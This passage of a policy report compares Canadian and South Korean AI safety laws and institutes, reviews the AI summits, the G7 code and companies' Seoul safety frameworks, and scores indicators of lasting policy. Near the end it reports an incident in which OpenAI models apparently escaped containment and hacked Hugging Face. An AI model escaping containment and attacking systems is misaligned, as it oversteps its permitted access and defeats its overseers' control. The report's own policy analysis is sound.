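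The House industry committee was reviewing C-27 clause by clause when the session ended (Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*). Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and killed every pending bill. A successor bill has to start again, with three readings in each chamber (Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025)).

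Prorogation kills popular and unpopular bills alike, so AIDA's death is weak evidence about its support. Which proposals came back is more informative. The privacy part of C-27 and a separate online harms bill died on the same day as AIDA. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election in April. His government's 2026 AI plan, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, promised new laws on privacy and online safety. Ministers have tabled legislation on both subjects, but nothing has replaced AIDA. One of the new bills, C-34, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots (Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

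The gap exists even though the government is aware of frontier risk. In November 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the possibility of a model going rogue "a real concern" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). But the legislation he cited covers deepfakes, surveillance-based pricing and the deletion of personal data. For frontier models he relied mostly on international work, including a proposed "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Solomon has also promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). Parliament could later give that regulator duties on frontier models, which would be easier than creating a new body for them.

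### Canada's institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute began as an item in the 2024 federal budget, which also included C$2 billion for computing power (The Logic's *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing, lists the institute's initial funding as C$50 million over five years. The institute is an office within the industry department, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

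The institute does most of its research through other organizations, funding academics through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and running government projects with the National Research Council. By late 2025 it had announced ten small research grants and two longer collaborations, and started 13 government projects. Some of this work concerns frontier AI, such as research on autonomous agents and joint model evaluations with other countries. The two collaborations are on other topics, fake evidence in the courts and bias against dialects. The institute has also given C$1 million to alignment research led by its British counterpart.

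After Trudeau left, Carney's government promised the institute another C$50 million in its strategy to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. That doubles the institute's total, although the strategy does not specify over how many years. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts the whole plan at C$2.3 billion, so the C$50 million is about 2 percent of it. Solomon also points to C$150 million for a project by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to build safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). Jäger says that sum includes German money.

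The institute's staffing is hard to judge because the department's briefing lists its projects and partners but gives no headcount. A body that mostly funds other people's research could run with very few technical staff, so if companies gave the institute access to unreleased models, it might have to rely on partners to test them.

### How South Korea's act passed

South Korean legislators first introduced an AI bill in July 2020. The early bills lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024, much as C-27 did eight months later. Unlike in Canada, members of the next Assembly quickly introduced new bills and merged 19 of them into a single text with support from both main parties, according to the OECD.

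President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Assembly passed the Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*). The act then went to an acting president, Choi Sang-mok, who had 15 days to promulgate or veto it (IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It became law on 21 January 2025.

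South Korea's AI Basic Act passed 260 to 1 during a constitutional crisis, but the vote can't show how many members wanted its safety rules. Much of the act helps the AI industry through research funding, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and support for small companies, so a legislator who cared only about growth had good reason to vote for it. *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, from the US government's International Trade Administration, describes the act's purpose as advancing national competitiveness while ensuring ethical standards and public trust.

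### The duties on high-compute models

The act's frontier provision covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The decree puts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The government can change the threshold without another vote in the Assembly.

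The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. If a developer neglects the high-compute duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only for disobeying that order.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), an October report on an Amazon Web Services event, describes the first year as one of guidance more than punishment, an approach the company praised as a model for other countries. Praise from a company that the act regulates is weak evidence that the approach works, but it suggests that the act has not been a heavy burden so far.

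By the test applied to the EU and state laws, the Korean duties are in force but their penalties are suspended, and there is no public record of the ministry using its powers against a frontier developer. Because of the delay in penalties, the act's first eleven months provide almost no evidence of whether the government is willing to enforce it. A grace period is reasonable, though, for a new law with unclear terms, and industry was still complaining in July that it was hard to tell which systems count as "high-impact".

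Legislators passed the first revision of the act, which merged nine bills, on 30 December 2025, three weeks before the act took effect. The revision mostly gave a legal basis to initiatives announced since 2024, such as the rebranding of the presidential AI committee (MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025)). Further provisions took effect in July 2026, including one on public bodies giving priority consideration to AI products, as Edaily reported that month. South Korea's legislators mainly added to their law, and much of what they added promotes AI, whereas Colorado and New York delayed or weakened their laws before they took effect.

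### South Korea's institute and its budget

The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the act passed. Like the statutes behind several of Biden's measures, the act permits such an institute but does not require it, so the science minister could close it without breaking the law.

Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described its work in an interview with the news site ZDNet Korea (김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). The institute has assessed models in the government's programme to build Korean foundation models, helped check AI systems before the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly used them, and worked with a Singaporean institute to study the safety of AI agents. It cannot approve or stop a release. The director said that getting access to models before release is still a problem, because companies don't grant it just because the institute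 asks. So although the institute has a statutory basis, it depends on developers' goodwill, like its counterparts in Britain and the United States.

It also has very few people to do the testing. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted six technical evaluators in September, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure is well above the "more than 100" technical staff that the UK government reported in January, so the definitions may differ, but no plausible definition would close the gap between South Korea and Britain.

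South Korea's spending on AI safety is growing but remains a low priority. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party legislator, obtained from the science ministry. The ministry classed no spending as AI safety and trust in 2023. For 2027 it proposed 27.4 billion won (about $18 million), 36 percent more than in 2026. Proposed spending on AI performance and infrastructure rose 116 percent over the same year, to 6.149 trillion won.

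| | Performance and infrastructure spending for each won spent on safety |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 36 won |
| 2027, proposed | 224 won |
| 2027, without the largest purchase of AI chips | 84 won |

The last row removes a single 3.85 trillion won project to buy servers with graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI. That purchase explains much, but not all, of the widening gap. Safety funding rose in amount but fell as a share, so whether South Korea's attention to safety grew depends on the measure. The amount seems more relevant to policy depth because it determines what the institute can do. But the safety figure overstates funding for frontier work because it also covers deepfakes and ethics assessments.

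Criticism from within the governing party may have had some effect. The science ministry said in October that it would announce safety measures in December (Edaily, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)*, 2026). The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with about 9.4 trillion won for AI. Industry complained that the government should also buy more Korean AI (김, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, 2026).

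### A bill, a budget and a law compared

An introduced bill turned out to be a poor sign of durable attention, and what happened after the bills died was more useful evidence. In late 2023, Canada arguably looked closer than South Korea to regulating general-purpose models, because its bill had government backing and a minister was proposing amendments to cover them. After both countries' bills died, Korean legislators started again within months, while Canada's government revived its privacy and online safety plans but not AIDA.

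Funded bodies did better, and both institutes outlasted the leaders who were in office when they opened. Their survival is only a modest test of the money indicator, because a new government had little reason to close institutes that cost little and cannot force companies to do anything. The institutes' different legal positions had no visible effect on their survival.

If neither country legislates further, the Basic Act will still bind Korean developers above the compute threshold in 2030, while Canadian developers will have no such duties. But on present evidence, the Act is a deeper commitment to industrial policy than to frontier safety. A future Assembly could keep the subsidies and drop the high-compute duties by amending one article.

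The comparison can't isolate the effect of having a statute, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Canada changed leaders but kept the same party in power. In South Korea, the other main party took over when Lee Jae Myung won the presidency in June 2025, but his Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly and had voted for the act. Neither case tests what happens when opponents of a policy take over, which Lewis's work suggests is when a policy is most at risk. The rules also differ, because a Canadian prime minister can end a session and every bill in it, while a Korean president can't dissolve the Assembly. The Basic Act therefore could not have died the way C-27 did.

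A better test of the Korean act should come in 2027, once the ministry can impose fines. If the ministry then orders a large foreign developer to fix a safety failure, the act will look much more substantial than it does now. If the ministry extends the grace period, or no developer ever reports under the high-compute rules, its safety provisions will look mostly symbolic.

### The indicators at the three dates

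The legal basis indicator clearly distinguished the two countries in February 2025, but used alone it would have made South Korea seem more able to oversee frontier models than it was. Staffing gives a more accurate picture, at least for South Korea. Survival was uninformative then because Trudeau was still in office and South Korea's Constitutional Court had not yet removed Yoon.

| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
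|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Canada: none. South Korea: none | Canada: none. South Korea: act promulgated, not yet in force | Canada: none on frontier models. South Korea: act in force, fines suspended |
| Money | Canada: no institute yet. South Korea: nothing classed as AI safety | Canada: C$50 million over five years. South Korea: a first safety budget, from 2024 | Canada: another C$50 million promised. South Korea: 27.4 billion won proposed for 2027 |
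| People | No institute in either country | Both institutes three months old | Canada: no headcount in the department's briefing. South Korea: six technical evaluators |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested | Untested | Canada: institute kept and expanded, bill not revived. South Korea: act and institute kept |
| Legislative activity | Canada: government bill in committee, with amendments proposed. South Korea: bills in committee | Canada: bill dead. South Korea: 19 bills merged and passed | Canada: chatbot and privacy legislation tabled. South Korea: act amended, mostly to promote AI |

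## The AI summits and the commitments made at them

Joint declarations by governments are among the weakest legal bases for commitments, since any signatory can ignore them. Four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 each produced a declaration, and the last two declarations contain much less about frontier risk than the first two. Some of the work promised at the early summits has still continued, even though the leaders of Britain, South Korea and the United States at the time have all left office.

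### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

| Summit | Who signed the declaration | Main theme | Frontier risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Safety of frontier models | Central |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three themes |
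| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain | Investment and public benefit | Marginal |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 signatories at first, including the US and China | Sharing AI's benefits | General support for secure AI |
| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | Not yet held | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | "Safe use" is part of one of two priorities |

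At Bletchley Park, governments called on frontier developers to commit to testing and transparency. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described China's participation as a boon because it gave rival governments a common language for discussing safety. It also predicted that later hosts would be as free as Britain had been to fit the agenda to their national goals.

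The Seoul summit produced more substantive commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks, according to the law firm Freshfields. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit.

France had other priorities for the Paris summit. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that the programme did not follow up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised to publish by then. The US and Britain both refused to sign the declaration. The US vice president, JD Vance, used his speech to criticise "hand-wringing about safety", whereas Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national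 security. Counting signatures would treat the two refusals as equivalent, although Britain may have been defending the Bletchley approach.

The New Delhi declaration had far more supporters but little content. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed it at first, and it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The total later reached 91 (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). Countries can more easily support a declaration that does not commit them to anything, so the United States' return as a signatory is weak evidence of renewed concern about safety.

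The next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run it (BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)), with a budget of nearly 6 million francs (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will co-chair it and host another in 2028 (Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026)). The series therefore has hosts through 2028, but since Paris it has mostly stopped being a forum on frontier safety.

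### What the G7 texts show

The summit declarations had different signatories each time, which makes them hard to compare. Documents from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, are a more consistent source. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, traced the treatment of AI in G7 documents since French president François Mitterrand first raised the subject there in 1982. The article relies on a close reading of each text's emphasis, supported by one word count.

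Kraus found that the G7's emphasis shifted from AI's benefits toward its risks, then most of the way back. AI disappeared from G7 documents for more than three decades and returned in 2016, and the texts of the next few years concentrated on its benefits, with some attention to risk. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that covered testing for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The 2024 texts covered both risks and benefits. The leaders' *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of June 2025 does not contain the word "safety". The main problems it raises are the strain on power grids and the danger that some people will miss out on the technology.

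The zero is striking, but Kraus gives no matching counts for earlier years. The comparison is also partly between different kinds of document, and a code of conduct for developers will naturally contain more about testing than a leaders' statement on prosperity. The content is more persuasive evidence than the count, because the 2025 statement also does not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats under any name.

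Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the change to the Trump administration, because France had already turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models by late 2023. The article appeared in August 2025, before the White House took up frontier testing again, so it can't show whether the change of emphasis lasted.

The 2023 code also remained in use after leaders stopped using the language that produced it, though their statements alone would not show this. In February 2025 the G7 process launched a reporting system in which developers answer a long questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

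### The frameworks companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most specific promise of the summit series. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which 16 developers agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework focused on severe risks. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later.

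Three outside groups have checked the promise to publish.

| Date | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | Of 16 signatories, 6 complied fully, 4 partly and 6 fell short |
| Late 2025 | METR, which evaluates AI models | Of 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework, including 10 of the original 16 |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Of the 7 signatories it graded, 5 had published a framework |

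The February figures come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project gave even the best framework only a B-, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Of the eight signatories without a qualifying framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a document about AI on its devices, and the other six, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing.

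The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to comply. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The other companies faced no second deadline. Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still not published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has, however, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It may take commitments more seriously when a regulator backs them.

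It is harder to tell whether companies still keep the rest of the promise, but the frameworks are still in use. METR's *Published company policies* records that Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 later that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

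But the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that none of the five graded signatories with a framework still clearly stands by the strictest clause, the promise to stop. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It also found that xAI, the fifth, had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

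The Seoul text gives the companies a partial defence. It allows their approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, and this covers the clause about not deploying. A company that announces a weaker policy and gives its reasons may therefore still comply with the letter of the agreement. The institute is also not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, whose users can build in their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

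### The network of institutes

In November 2024 the Biden administration launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* sets out their founding plans, which included joint research on the risks of advanced AI and work on common approaches to testing.

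In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which became the network's coordinator at the same meeting, said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omitted the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names, but no member had left the network.

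The network's output is useful but small. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, 20 months after its launch. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent evaluators on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. Members have also published short papers on narrower questions. Canada's institute, for example, argued for being open about methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. The network plans to focus its next guidance on AI agents.

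This is much of the network's original function, with less emphasis on risk. But the guidance is voluntary, and membership requires little. The US centre remained a member in a year when it had no permanent director and stopped publishing its own evaluations, so a full list of members is weak evidence of how much each one contributes.

### The scientific report

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A draft came out at the Seoul summit (*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025)), and the first full edition, by about 100 scientists, was ready for the Paris summit. RUSI complains that the French hosts sidelined it and played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. Interim updates still followed in 2025, and a second full edition came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

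Britain backs the report, according to Kraus, but it is unclear how much the report costs or whether any other government helps pay for it. Dependence on one government has protected the report from hosts who had little interest in it, but it also means that a single British spending decision could end the report. The next full edition will show whether the report can stay on a yearly schedule now that the following summit is in June instead of February.

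### Owners, deadlines and budgets

Three features might explain why some of these promises lasted: a named owner, a recurring deadline and a budget.

| Promise | Owner | Deadline | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | The same chair throughout | An edition for each summit so far | British backing | Still appearing, with the same purpose |
| Network of institutes | Britain, since December 2025 | Regular meetings | Members' own budgets | Same members, narrower purpose |
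| Summit series | A new host each time | Every 6 to 16 months | Each host pays | Continuing, with a different purpose |
| Company frameworks | Each company | One, in February 2025 | Companies' own | Mostly published, with the strictest clause weakened |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Nobody | One, in February 2025 | None | No agreed thresholds |

The pattern fits the idea reasonably well. The one promise with no owner and no money produced nothing visible, and the one with an owner, a date and money has changed least. The summit series also has all three, but its owner changes every time, and each new host can choose a new subject. This suggests a refinement: a budget and a recurring date seem enough to keep an event going, but it may also need a permanent owner to keep the same purpose.

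With only five cases, another explanation fits almost as well, which is that the promises that lasted were the ones that restricted nobody. A scientific report and a guide for evaluators require little from governments and leave companies free to act as they like. Agreed thresholds and the clause about not deploying a model could have forced someone to stop a profitable product, and those parts failed or weakened. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if governments gave a demanding promise a permanent owner and a budget. If an international body with its own staff were responsible for setting thresholds and still set none, the lack of an owner could no longer be the main reason for the failure.

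### Were the texts ever meant to bind?

It may be unfair to judge declarations by what they enforced, since diplomats did not expect them to enforce anything. A policymaker familiar with the 2023 negotiations told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely soon, and that the G7 code was meant to establish basic principles and a shared vocabulary for more ambitious proposals later. By that standard, Bletchley Park and Seoul did fairly well. California has since written the idea of a published safety framework into law.

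Nobody can sue over a broken pledge, but a pledge can still be checked. The Seoul promise named the companies, the product and the date, so volunteers could grade it within days of the deadline. The promise of testing access made at Bletchley Park was also checkable. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet given Britain's institute the access they promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The New Delhi declaration contains no comparable promise that outsiders could check.

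Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking whether the framework exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave low marks overall. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This vagueness matters more now that laws rely on the frameworks, because a regulator can hold a company only to what it wrote in its framework.

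### The indicators at the three dates

The scientific report from Bletchley Park lasted, though anyone judging by legal basis alone at the end of 2023 would have expected nothing from the summit to last. The best clue available then was that the report had a named chair and a job to finish. Attention was a misleading guide throughout, since the New Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Park declaration but committed them to less.

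| Indicator | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | One non-binding declaration | Three non-binding declarations; 20 companies signed up to the Seoul pledge | Four non-binding declarations; California requires large developers to have safety frameworks |
| Money | None attached to the declaration | British backing for the scientific report; none for work on thresholds | The same for the report; nearly 6 million francs for the Geneva summit |
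| People | A chair for the scientific report | About 100 scientists on the report; ten members in the institute network | The same chair; Britain coordinating the network; a delegate for Geneva |
| Survival across a change of government | Untested | US and Britain refused to sign in Paris; report published but sidelined | Series, network and report all continuing; the first two with changed purposes |
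| Legislative activity | No vote needed | No vote needed | No vote needed |

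## How well each indicator predicted what lasted

Staffing was the only indicator that predicted what would last better than a blanket guess that everything would, and its lead came from a single case. The first table below gives early readings for 18 policies, bodies and proposed laws, and their state in December 2026. An indicator reads as "deep" if it met one of these conditions:

- **Legal basis:** undoing the policy would take a legislature's vote. The EU's provisional deal of 2023 qualifies, because negotiators had settled the main terms.
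- **Money:** a government had promised funding beyond the coming year.
- **People:** a permanent head or an expert team was already at work.
- **Survival:** the policy still existed in February 2025, at least six months after a change of government.
- **Bills and hearings:** by the end of 2023, a bill had reached committee or hearings had surged.

The entries for legal basis, money and people describe each policy as it stood at the end of 2023, or in February 2025 for policies that began after 2023. A dash means that the indicator did not apply or that there was too little public information.

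| Policy, body or proposal | Legal basis | Money | People | Survival | Bills and hearings | In name, December 2026 | In function, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges (2023) | Shallow | Shallow | Shallow | – | – | Yes | No; the Accord has largely replaced them |
| Reporting duty in Biden's order (2023) | Shallow | Shallow | Shallow | – | – | No | No |
| US centre (2023) | Shallow | Shallow | Shallow | – | – | Yes | Partly |
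| UK institute (2023) | Shallow | Deep | Deep | Deep | – | Yes | Yes |
| EU frontier duties (2023) | Deep | Shallow | Shallow | Deep | Deep | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley scientific report (2023) | Shallow | Shallow | Deep | Deep | – | Yes | Yes |
| AI summits (2023) | Shallow | Shallow | Shallow | Deep | – | Yes | No; new purpose |
| Companies' safety frameworks (2024) | Shallow | – | – | – | – | Mostly | Partly |
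| Network of institutes (2024) | Shallow | Shallow | – | – | – | Yes | Mostly |
| Canada's institute (2024) | Shallow | Deep | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's institute (2024) | Shallow | Shallow | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's high-compute duties (2024) | Deep | – | – | – | Deep | Yes | Partly |
| AI Diffusion rule (2025) | Shallow | – | – | – | – | No | No |
| Canada's AIDA (bill) | – | – | – | – | Deep | No | No |
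| Frontier law in the US Congress | – | – | – | – | Deep | No | No |
| Frontier law in Britain | – | – | – | – | Shallow | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | – | – | – | – | Shallow | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | – | – | – | – | Shallow | Yes | Partly; in force from January 2027 |

The next table counts the results by function. Results marked "partly" or "mostly" count as lasting. A false alarm is a shallow reading for something that lasted. A miss is a deep reading for something that lost its force or never became law. The last column gives the score for guessing "it will last" every time.

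| Indicator | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Share of hits | Always guessing "it will last" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6/13 | 9/13 |
| Money | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| People | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5/7 | 4/7 |
| Survival | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Bills and hearings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

There are too few cases for a statistical test, and many of them share a cause. One president ended both the reporting duty and the diffusion rule, and the summits and the scientific report came out of the same meeting. Hindsight may also have influenced the readings. Staffing's lead is especially fragile. On the seven policies with readings for legal basis, money and staffing, staffing was right five times and the other two were right four times each. One of staffing's five correct predictions was for the scientific report, which had a chair but no staff to count.

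Legal basis, money and people together gave six deep readings, covering five policies, and all five policies lasted at least in part. The same three indicators gave 24 shallow readings, of which only 10 were right. A firm early commitment was therefore a good sign that a policy would last, but the lack of one was weak evidence that it would fade. Most of the policies that lasted despite shallow readings were small bodies or voluntary arrangements, which nobody had much reason to end.

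Legal basis correctly predicted the outcome for all four measures that compel companies to act (Biden's reporting duty, the diffusion rule, and the EU and Korean duties), but for only two of the other nine. This pattern emerged only after the results were in, so it needs testing on new cases.

Bills and hearings predicted lasting attention as poorly as the research on friction suggested they would. Two of the four legislatures that were busy with AI in 2023 now have a frontier law, as do two of the three that were not. Survival can also mislead, since the US centre was still working a year after Trump took office but stopped publishing within the next seven months.

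If "partly" is counted as failure, the share of correct predictions rises to 7 of 13 for legal basis, 6 of 10 for money and 6 of 7 for people, and stays the same for the other two indicators. The legal-basis prediction for South Korea's duties also becomes wrong. Survival in name would have been a nearly useless outcome to predict, because 11 of the 13 policies scored on legal basis still exist in some form.

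### Two forecasts from the time

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that society would give the problem something close to the attention it deserved. Barnett expected AI to improve visibly over years, so that people would notice failures and governments would tighten the rules as models grew stronger. Many stories of AI catastrophe instead assume that people ignore the danger until it is too late. The essay concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be any good. Its most specific forecast was a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

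The best evidence for Barnett's view is that government attention returned in 2026 as models became more dangerous, even under a president who had campaigned against Biden's order. The EU, South Korea and several US states also have frontier AI laws that did not exist when Barnett wrote.

However, the essay's leading example of serious attention was Biden's order, which lasted less than 15 months. Rules have not tightened steadily either, since American developers have fewer federal duties than in early 2024. No federal rule yet requires tests for deception, though that forecast has eight years left. A reader replied to ask how often political talk leads to real action, and worried that governments would delay measures, dilute them or divert them to lesser risks. All three happened. Britain delayed its bill, New York diluted the RAISE Act, and the summits moved on to other subjects.

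Thirteen months later, the policy researcher Anton Leicht was much gloomier in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). He judged that the "policy window" ChatGPT had opened, the period when new measures were politically possible, had been too small for advocates' ambitions. Rules on future dangers impose burdens immediately but bring benefits later, so opposition to them grows faster than support. Leicht also feared that early warnings would make officials doubt better-founded ones later. In Leicht's view, advocates would have done better to build and fund AI safety institutes and establish them in law, because the institutes attract little opposition and would have credibility when the next window opened.

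Much of Leicht's assessment held up. Leicht saw that Biden's order was in danger seven weeks before Trump revoked it, and that Labour was mostly keeping the Conservatives' commitments. All four national institutes in the table still exist. But Leicht also doubted that the advocacy of 2023 and 2024 had much improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028, and legislation has since fared better than that suggests. California and New York passed frontier laws within about a year, and the EU kept its frontier duties and began to enforce them. None of these laws is comprehensive, so Leicht could still be right about comprehensive legislation.

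The fear about early warnings has not come true so far, at least for cyberattacks. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of AI safety advocates, conceded in 2026 that the cyber risks were "more on the real side".

After the Paris summit, Leicht wrote in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that voters did not rank AI safety among their priorities and that neither American party had adopted it. Leicht advised advocates not to count on a disaster to change this, because AI might go well until it went very badly, and also advised against spending political capital on state bills. But alarming but limited incidents did revive interest in 2026, and state laws are still the only statutes on frontier AI in the United States.

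The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Barnett was mostly right that attention would return, and Leicht was mostly right that the first surge would leave little behind in Washington. Leicht also considered who opposed each policy and which party it had become associated with, which the five indicators omit. Organised opposition is hard to count, but it would have shown that both Biden's order and California's SB 1047 were vulnerable.

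### Why attention returned in 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely free of regulation, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. By early May, officials were considering a formal government review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett wanted models released only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). No institution changed enough in those weeks to explain the reversal, so Mythos almost certainly caused it.

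OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July had a similar effect. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and a new House bill would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). More proposals followed:

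- In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).
- In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).
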